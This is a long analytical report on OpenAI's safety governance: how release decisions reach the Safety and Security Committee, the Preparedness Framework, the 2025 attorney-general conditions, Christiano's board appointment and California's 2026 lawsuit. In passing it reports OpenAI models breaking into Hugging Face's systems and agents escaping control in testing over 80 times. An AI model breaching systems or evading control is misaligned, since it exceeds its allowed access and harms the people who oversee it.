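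The opposing reading is that the board was in a strong position and handled the dismissal badly. It told hundreds of employees that their chief executive was gone, gave them one vague sentence of explanation, and surprised the company's most important partner. It had no permanent successor ready, and at least one of the four directors was not committed enough to withstand a few days of anger. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. In their announcement, the directors cited a "deliberative review process", but it had given Altman no chance to respond and so was unlikely to persuade people who admired him.

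The directors had some excuse for acting quickly and in secret. They did not trust Altman, yet he was their main source of information about the company, a position Toner called "totally impossible", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. A full inquiry would have depended on people who worked for him, and advance notice would have given him time to organise. McCauley testified that after the dismissal the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

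This explains why the board kept its plans secret before the announcement, but not why it offered so little evidence afterwards. Sutskever had assembled a file, and Murati, a respected executive, shared some of the directors' doubts. The directors may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect the employees who had helped them. Even so, they left the staff to decide whether to side with a leader they knew, without the evidence to assess the accusation against him.

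The opposing reading is largely right about why the reversal happened so fast. Microsoft's job offers would have mattered little if most employees had wanted to stay, and a detailed explanation might have kept more of them. The reading is less convincing as evidence that a better-prepared board would have won, because Microsoft would still have supplied the money and computers, and many employees would still have preferred Altman.

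A board would find it easier to win a dispute over one release than one over who runs the company. Staff who would resign to save a popular chief executive might accept delaying a model by a month, especially if the board could show them a failed test. The directors would still need to hear about the failed test before the release.

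## How a decision reaches OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after an earlier set of directors tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The SSC's chair has since testified that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. But the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not require anyone to send a release decision to the committee before the release. Under the policy, staff test the model, an internal group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he picks decides. The committee may choose to look into the decision.

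### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI announced the first version of the committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's work on controlling very advanced AI. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Altman and five of his subordinates therefore held six of the nine seats.

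The board gave the committee 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and recommend changes. Including the staff who ran those processes made sense for the review. The same group would have been poorly suited to overseeing releases, because Altman would have been checking decisions that he or his staff had made.

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI published the recommendations and announced that the SSC would become an independent committee of the board. Altman and the five employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board a month earlier, became its chair.

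| | May 2024 | From September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter |
| Other directors | Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman | Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman |
| Employees | Five | None |

OpenAI (2025) later described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. Kolter was still chair in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The other three members were still directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so the committee's membership has probably not changed. But OpenAI added two directors to the Foundation's board in July 2026, and the board could have put either of them on the committee.

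"Independent" here means no member works for OpenAI. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the board of the for-profit company whose releases they review, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. Kolter is the only member who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's.

### The unpublished resolution

The nonprofit's board defined the new committee's authority on 15 September 2024 by unanimous written consent, which means every director signed the resolution instead of voting on it at a meeting. Altman was a director, so he must have signed it.

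OpenAI has not published the resolution, but one passage became public in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), part of the settlement that let the company restructure. The passage makes the SSC responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, in both developing and deploying models. Including development is useful because a model can do damage before anyone outside OpenAI has access to it.

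The quoted words do not give the SSC power to stop anything, but the memorandum also states that the SSC already had authority to halt releases by October 2025. Either another part of the resolution grants this power, or OpenAI had come to accept it in practice. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement described the SSC as overseeing launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay them, but did not make clear whether the SSC could act by itself.

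The full text of the resolution might show whether Kolter can order a delay on his own between meetings or needs other members' votes, and whether the board can overrule the committee. It might also require the chief executive to give the committee a set number of days' notice of a planned release. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution. The request seems modest, since a list of a committee's powers is unlikely to contain trade secrets.

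### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its version of 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", by which OpenAI means a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A decision can go through five stages:

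1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.
3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning "the CEO or a person designated by them", makes the final decision.
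4. The SSC "can review decisions" and require reports from leadership.
5. The board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course of action.

The SAG decides whether the framework applies to a borderline model and whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

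The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) depends heavily on the leaders it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, and OpenAI specifies that the SAG cannot "filibuster". *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of the policy, likewise leaves the final decision to leadership after the SAG gives its guidance.

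Suppose a new model reaches the High level for cyberattacks. On Monday the SAG finds that the company's monitoring would miss too many attackers and recommends offering the model only to vetted security firms. On Tuesday the chief executive decides to release it to everyone on Thursday.

It is unclear whether the chief executive has broken the policy. Before release, a High-level model "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the SAG is responsible for judging whether it does. But leadership's powers include "accepting any residual risks". This is more naturally read as covering only the risk that remains once the safeguards are sufficient, because otherwise "must" would have no force. The chief executive could reply that the SAG only advises and that he considers the monitoring sufficient. Nobody below the board has the authority to settle the question.

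The title of a 2025 paper by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, is also its conclusion. That is a fair description of the decision chain, since a chief executive can follow every stage and still release a model with safeguards that his own experts rejected. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argues that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it settles little about the level of assurance OpenAI needs.

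OpenAI promises to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, so they could find out if the chief executive had gone against the group's advice.

The SSC might not find out by then. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but the committee first has to know there is something to ask about. No clause requires leadership to notify it of a decision, even when leadership rejects the SAG's advice or the SAG is using its fast-track procedure for an urgent danger. The framework also lets the board, not the committee, reverse a decision. Before Thursday, Kolter would have to hear about the release, get the reports and persuade most of the board.

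OpenAI's practice seems to be better than its written policy. Kolter has referred to a "final review" by the committee, and the California Attorney General's memorandum describes an "effective approval right" that the committee had in practice before the 2025 recapitalization. The settlement was meant to put that right into a contract, and it confirmed that the committee can halt a release. As Not For Private Gain points out, the framework still doesn't mention this power. An employee who consulted it would be misled about who can stop a launch.

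The committee also relies on company staff for its evidence. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, including a preparedness team that deals with the framework, as Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). Three months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Losing such a team would hurt the committee because its part-time members cannot test a model themselves.

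### Reports of noncompliance

Employees who think OpenAI has broken the framework can report this under its separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" potential violations, and to take proportionate corrective action if a report proves correct.

The promise covers violations that staff report and those that OpenAI finds in other ways, so it is broader than Anthropic's current procedure, which begins only when someone makes a report. The noncompliance clause in OpenAI's framework otherwise specifies much less. It does not mention the board or the SSC, name an investigator or set a deadline, whereas Anthropic must update its board every quarter on all reports.

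The framework does not require anyone to pass reports of noncompliance to the SSC, though the Raising Concerns Policy or the unpublished resolution might. The SSC could also create this duty itself by requiring leadership to send it a monthly list of every complaint, since it has the power to require reports.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers, or breaches of the statute, anonymously. Developers must generally share these reports with their directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, those directors would include D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who sit on the for-profit company's board. However, a complaint that OpenAI had skipped a step in the Preparedness Framework might not qualify, because the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the statute is its *Frontier Governance Framework*.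 A quarterly update could also arrive long after the launch the employee was worried about.

### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI can lower its requirements without rewriting the framework if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then reduce the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

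- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

For example, OpenAI's safeguards might stop 99 of every 100 people who seek help with a biological weapon, while a rival's stop only 40. Anyone OpenAI turns away can try the rival, so OpenAI's strictness now prevents fewer attacks than it used to. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 90 and argue that the world was hardly more dangerous. But it could use much the same argument to go from 90 to 80, and it would still be far more protective than the rival. Only the rule against increasing overall risk would limit these reductions, and OpenAI would judge its own compliance with that rule.

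The clause does not give the SSC a vote. OpenAI's chief executive would presumably decide as usual, after taking advice from the SAG. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

OpenAI may not need the clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a careless rival has raised that baseline, the SAG could find weaker safeguards sufficient as part of an ordinary review. Nobody would have to call this an adjustment, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to announce one.

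### The rewrite OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI models had recently broken into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, and an unreleased model called Astra seemed to be nearing or past the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way.

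OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level under the existing framework. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains how OpenAI contains, tests and monitors its models, but is not a new edition of the policy.

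The delay does not necessarily break OpenAI's promise to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, because a private review that changed nothing would satisfy it. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need, but it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Astra reached it before OpenAI had updated the framework, so the SSC had no published standard for judging whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

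OpenAI can adopt a new version of its safety policy without the SSC's approval. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it does for a release. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision but, unlike Anthropic's board, does not have to approve changes before they take effect.

### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter testified about the committee's record on 12 May 2026, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Lopatto and Field also reported the two formal requests. Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

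Kolter's testimony about the delays is the best public evidence that the SSC can affect a release. He had an interest in making his committee look effective, but he was under oath, and many people at OpenAI would know if the delays had never happened. There is no comparable account of Anthropic's board or trust delaying a model's release.

Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. If OpenAI waits for the committee to finish its review, members have time to understand the evidence and can delay a release by asking a good question, without accusing anyone of breaking the policy. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI's directors learned of a skipped safety review only after the test had taken place.

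The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Executives may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for minor delays, such as a few days for another test. Executives would have more reason to resist a two-month delay to OpenAI's main product just as a competitor was launching its own. Kolter's testimony covers requests that the company accepted, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the chief executive refused one.

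The published accounts of his testimony do not give the names of the two models, the dates of the committee's requests, or the length of the delays. Kolter became chair in September 2024, so both requests probably date from the 20 months before the trial.

They also don't reveal whether OpenAI was about to depart from its safety policy. The SSC can hold back a model even if the framework would permit its release, so both requests may have been extra precautions for launches that broke no rule. Stopping a launch that leadership had approved despite the SAG finding the safeguards insufficient would be a much more impressive use of the committee's power. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date, length and reason for each delay, probably without revealing anything sensitive about the models.

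## The attorney general conditions on OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

Until October 2025, the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt a model depended on the nonprofit's board, which had created the committee and could have abolished it. OpenAI then promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep this power. They in turn agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, which turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The terms are in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General, dated 27 October 2025 (the California MOU), and in Delaware's Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement).

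### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity based in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. In December 2024, the California office reminded OpenAI that its articles of incorporation had "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to its charitable purpose, as Johnson reported for the news site CalMatters.

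OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan in 2025 at the prompting of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. They could still have sued to block the revised plan, so OpenAI had a strong reason to accept their conditions.

### What OpenAI promised California

Paragraph 2 of the MOU gives the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove them, though the MOU does not describe that power as exclusive. Both powers last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, which only its board can decide to give up. Paragraph 7 requires the Foundation's written approval before the PBC changes its stated mission, sells the company or creates most kinds of new stock that can vote for directors.

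Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI PBC's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", whereas directors of other PBCs balance their mission against stockholders' interests. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain calls this mission-only duty the most important concession.

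Suppose that delaying a model by two months would cost the PBC $500 million in sales but allow a better test of its safeguards. Another PBC's directors could weigh the lost sales against the value of the test, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the sales. This duty is in the PBC's charter as well as in a promise to a state official, so a director who weighed the sales would violate both.

The duty will be hard to enforce, though. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue, so executives could present a release date as a product decision. A director could also argue that early sales serve the mission because they pay for safety research or keep OpenAI ahead of a careless rival, and the mission is broad enough to support that argument. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that the leading AI companies all purport to benefit humanity.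 A goal they share will rarely settle whether one of them should release a particular model. The duty also binds only directors, and the chief executive may decide on many releases without bringing them to the board.

Paragraph 9 gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee already had this right in practice, and the nonprofit and the PBC must now put it into a contract. An approval right could be more useful than a power to halt, because the PBC would have to ask the committee and wait for an answer, while the committee can halt a release only if it hears about it in time and acts. That would make up for the fact that the Preparedness Framework does not require anyone to tell the SSC about a release. But OpenAI has not published the contract, and "effective" could describe something weaker, such as a chance to object.

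Paragraph 10 keeps the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, off the PBC's board but lets him attend all of its meetings and those of its committees. He receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This should stop the directors from keeping information from him, but it will not help if executives keep information from the directors, as they reportedly did about the Indian test of GPT-4 in 2022.

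Under paragraph 11, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore halt a release without showing that OpenAI has departed from its safety policy, for example if a model has passed every test but the members do not trust the tests. But it has no duty to halt a release, so it could also allow one that the policy forbids. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the MOU sets no minimum notice period.

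Other paragraphs deal with resources, people, information and disputes:

- **Paragraph 13:** The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- **Paragraph 14:** Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the SSC's chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
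- **Paragraph 15:** Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's board judges whether a director's outside interests are a problem.
- **Paragraph 17:** The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- **Paragraph 18:** Directors on one of the nonprofit's committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. OpenAI must give the office "timely information" about its operations.
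- **Paragraph 19:** The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- **Paragraph 24:** The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes about the MOU.

The 21-day rule gives the attorney general time to sue but no veto. The period starts only when his office has all the material facts. Under paragraph 20, he can hire experts to review the plan at the nonprofit's expense. Neither the 21-day rule nor paragraph 20's review power applies to the release of a model.

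Jennings obtained nearly the same promises, but only California secured promises to keep both headquarters in the state. California's MOU is also a signed agreement that names a court, whereas Delaware made the commitments a condition of not objecting. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general consented only on those conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

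### What changed, and what the nonprofit gave up

Most of the SSC's powers were not new. The deal made them harder to remove quietly, while the nonprofit lost some broader rights.

| | Before the recapitalization | After |
|---|---|---|
| SSC's review of how OpenAI develops and deploys models | Already existed, under the board's 2024 resolution | Continues, and California gets advance notice of material changes |
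| SSC's approval right | Existed in practice | The PBC and nonprofit must put it in a contract and send California a copy |
| SSC's power to halt a release | Already existed | Continues, and California gets advance notice of material changes |
| SSC chair's access to the for-profit's board | Not needed, because the nonprofit's board governed the for-profit | A right to attend meetings and receive information |
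| Priority of the mission over profit | Applied to the whole business | Applies to safety and security |
| Investors' profits | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No cap |

The company's old operating agreement, quoted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, put its duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". This priority applied to ordinary business decisions too, such as what to charge hospitals or whether to publish useful research. In such decisions, the PBC's directors may now weigh the mission against stockholders' returns.

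In exchange for giving up the profit caps, the nonprofit received about 26% of the PBC, then worth around $130 billion, and a promise of more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. Obsolete points out that the caps would have mattered only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, but that possibility is relevant to safety because uncapped investors have a reason to favour reckless plans with very large potential returns. An investor whose return is capped at 100 times the original stake gains nothing more from a plan that might multiply it by 1,000.

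### What the MOU leaves out

The MOU does not mention the Preparedness Framework by name. The closest reference is the phrase about risk thresholds in paragraph 11, and no paragraph requires OpenAI to tell the attorney general if it changes those thresholds. A departure from the safety policy is therefore not in itself a breach of the MOU. If the chief executive released a dangerous model without the safeguards the framework requires, and the SSC approved the release, OpenAI could still have kept all its promises in the MOU about the committee.

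The MOU also does not require OpenAI to report a breach of its safety policy to the attorney general. His staff could ask about a breach at a quarterly meeting, but only if they already knew enough to raise it.

The MOU sets no penalty for breaking a promise. The attorney general can ask the court to make OpenAI keep one, but unless the court issues an urgent order, a model could be on sale for months before a judge rules. The promises are durable, though, because neither side can end the MOU without the other's written consent.

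### If the PBC ignores a halt

Suppose the SSC orders OpenAI on Monday to hold back a model, and the chief executive releases it anyway on Wednesday.

Kolter could attend a PBC board meeting under paragraph 10 and object, but he could not vote. The PBC's directors could order the chief executive to withdraw the model, and paragraph 8 forbids them from considering the lost revenue. If they refused, the nonprofit could sue the PBC for breaking the contract described in paragraph 9. The nonprofit could also use paragraph 2 to replace the PBC's directors with people who would withdraw the model.

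Both of the nonprofit's options would probably need a majority of its board, unless the SSC has its own authority to sue. Most of those directors would be judging their own conduct, because nine of the 11 also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026.

The following vote counts assume that those nine are the whole PBC board, that they vote the same way on both boards, and that the nonprofit needs six votes to act. If the PBC's directors backed the release five to four, the four dissenters and the two nonprofit-only directors could enforce the halt by six votes to five. If six PBC directors backed the release, the nonprofit would have only five votes to enforce the halt, one too few. Before September 2026, when Kolter was the only nonprofit-only director, even a five-to-four split on the PBC board would have led to a five-five tie on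 the nonprofit board.

Legally, the overlap between the nonprofit and PBC boards should matter less for safety than for other business. Paragraph 5 requires nonprofit directors to serve the mission, and paragraph 8 holds PBC directors to the same standard on safety issues, so a director should reach the same answer on either board without considering profit. In practice, a director who approved a release on the PBC board is unlikely to condemn it later on the nonprofit board. Any financial tie the director has to OpenAI is also the same in both roles.

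The attorney general does not need any of these votes. He could go to the San Francisco court under paragraph 24 and argue that the SSC lacks the authority promised in paragraph 11 if the company can ignore its orders. But the MOU is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, not the PBC, so he would mainly be asking the court to make the nonprofit control its own company. Jennings could also go to court over Delaware's conditions.

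Both attorneys general would have to learn of the dispute before they could act. If Kolter phoned them on Wednesday, they could ask a judge for an urgent order that week. The MOU doesn't require him to call, and if he didn't, they might hear about the dispute from the news or at the next quarterly meeting.

### The case for and against the deal

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. Senator Chris Coons, in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), praised the deal for keeping the nonprofit in control while giving OpenAI the flexibility to compete.

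Obsolete quotes two former OpenAI employees who opposed the restructuring but saw benefits in it. Page Hedley, who helped organise the campaign against it, called the mission-only duty and the SSC's powers "silver linings". Todor Markov thought the outcome was better than expected, partly because the nonprofit directors' legal duty to the mission gives the attorneys general a continuing way to enforce it.

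Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two formal requests for delay that Kolter later described are some evidence against his claim. CalMatters (2025) reported that experts and advocates saw many ways the for-profit could end up in control. Hedley thought the near-identical boards seriously weakened the nonprofit's power to hire and fire PBC directors.

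The overlapping directors also have business interests. By Obsolete's count, four of the eight PBC directors when the deal was signed might not have qualified as independent under a stricter test than the PBC board's own. One was Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other three, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could benefit from its work. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that about two months later, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, held personal stakes. These stakes do not prove bias about safety, but a long pause in training could reduce OpenAI's need for chips.

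The deal looks better than OpenAI's original plan, which would have removed the nonprofit from oversight, but worse than the structure it replaced, which put the mission before profit in everything. That structure had not worked well either. It did not keep the directors informed in 2022, and their dismissal of Altman in 2023 did not last. The attorneys general kept the parts most useful for stopping a dangerous release but left them with people who mostly also run the PBC.

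### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 of its promises using public information:

| Grade | Promises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Nonprofit control, the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's approval right, its chair's access to meetings, meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
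| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only duty, resources for the nonprofit, independent directors |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Board committees and conflict-of-interest policies |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director, the annual report |

The critics found no clear breach. Their most common grade was "presumed compliant", which mostly means that outsiders could not check. For example, OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract that contains the approval right, so the critics assumed it existed.

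Not For Private Gain bases its doubts about compliance with the mission-only duty on safety failures, above all the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. These failures are weak evidence that directors violated the duty. Poor containment might show that executives were careless or in a hurry, but the duty concerns what directors consider, and the paper acknowledges that the SSC's role before the breach is unknown. To test compliance, the attorneys general would need board minutes or the papers that directors received before a decision.

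The concern about resources is better supported. The SSC's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

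The nonprofit can fix this itself, because paragraph 13 gives its board the final decision on what support it reasonably needs. It could ask the PBC for ten engineers to examine test results for the SSC. If the PBC refused, it would probably be breaking a contract, but it can't be said to have refused support that the nonprofit never requested.

OpenAI had not published its first annual report when Not For Private Gain released its grades, but the report was not due until late October. The critics want it to include the SSC's resources, the dates and reasons for any halts, what the committee knew before the July incident, and how directors handle their duties to two boards. Paragraph 17 requires none of this, so a report on charitable grants and medical uses of ChatGPT could arguably satisfy it while leaving the public no better informed about safety decisions.

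### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, and said he would be a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

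Whether this satisfies paragraph 14 depends on the word "current". The MOU requires that within a year "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, OpenAI had to take an existing director off the PBC's board, and appointing Christiano was not enough. If it refers to the time when OpenAI met the condition, he qualifies. His observer role should not matter, since an observer is not a director.

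The second reading is more plausible. As Delaware summarizes its condition, at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, must not serve on the PBC's board, and the two states are unlikely to have wanted different results. *OpenAI Report Card* also accepts that the appointment met the requirement, although it calls this the "bare minimum". Under the stricter reading, eight directors would have served on both boards instead of nine.

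Christiano's appointment probably adds more to the committee's expertise than it changes the balance of votes. Like Kolter, he can examine the evidence about a model himself, which matters because the committee has no known staff. He also has a reputation to protect outside OpenAI. If the company ignored him and he resigned, regulators and researchers would take his resignation seriously as a warning.

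In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he did not present his arrival as an endorsement. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while stressing that the numbers were subjective. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that a private contract and an unpublished resolution do not meet.

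Christiano still advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models, including OpenAI's. He has recused himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This removes a conflict of interest, but it also means he gave up some of his public work to join OpenAI's board.

### The Musk verdict and California's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the main remaining court challenge to the restructuring. Obsolete reported in 2025 that the judge had said she could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue. In 2026 the jury in *Musk v. Altman* found that he had sued too late, according to ArcaMax.

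The verdict left the recapitalization and both states' conditions in place. Because it was based on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. It also did not limit the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. The trial gave them new material. In May, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, wrote to Bonta about the Cerebras stakes, which it called "evidence of self-dealing".

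Bonta's office opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Delaware is not a party to the case.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Its first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the charity law that gave Bonta a say in the recapitalization. These laws let him sue the PBC directly, even though only the nonprofit is a party to the MOU.

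They also let him use a departure from OpenAI's own rules against the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it had proper safeguards. Such a failure does not in itself breach the MOU, but it can support a claim of deception if the company had told people it was following those policies.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking court orders to stop the practices, as well as any profits from them and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents in testing more than 80 times. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled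 large numbers of customers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for safety than the money.

The case also suggests the regular meetings in paragraph 18 did not give Bonta what he needed. His complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

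Bonta also sued the nonprofit, which makes the SSC's parent organisation a co-defendant with the company it is supposed to restrain. The suit could push the SSC to supervise testing more closely, but it could also make its members more guarded, because anything they write about a safety failure might become evidence against the nonprofit. The complaint already quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the board.

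### What a public offering could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public offering in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). An offering would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Foundation appoints the PBC's directors as long as it keeps its Class N stock, however many shares the public buys. The mission-only duty would also stay in the charter unless OpenAI amended it. Selling ordinary shares would require the 21-day notice to California only if it involved a change of control or another listed change.

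The SSC's approval right is less secure because it depends on a contract between two organisations with nearly the same directors. The organisations might weaken it before an offering to reassure investors that a committee could not hold up a major product. Paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to send California any material amendment "promptly", which could be after it takes effect. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice if the SSC's authority materially changes, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether a change was material.

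An offering would also require OpenAI to tell investors about important limits on its business, surely including a committee's power to stop a product. The disclosures might reveal what the approval right covers and whether the PBC must seek approval before each release.

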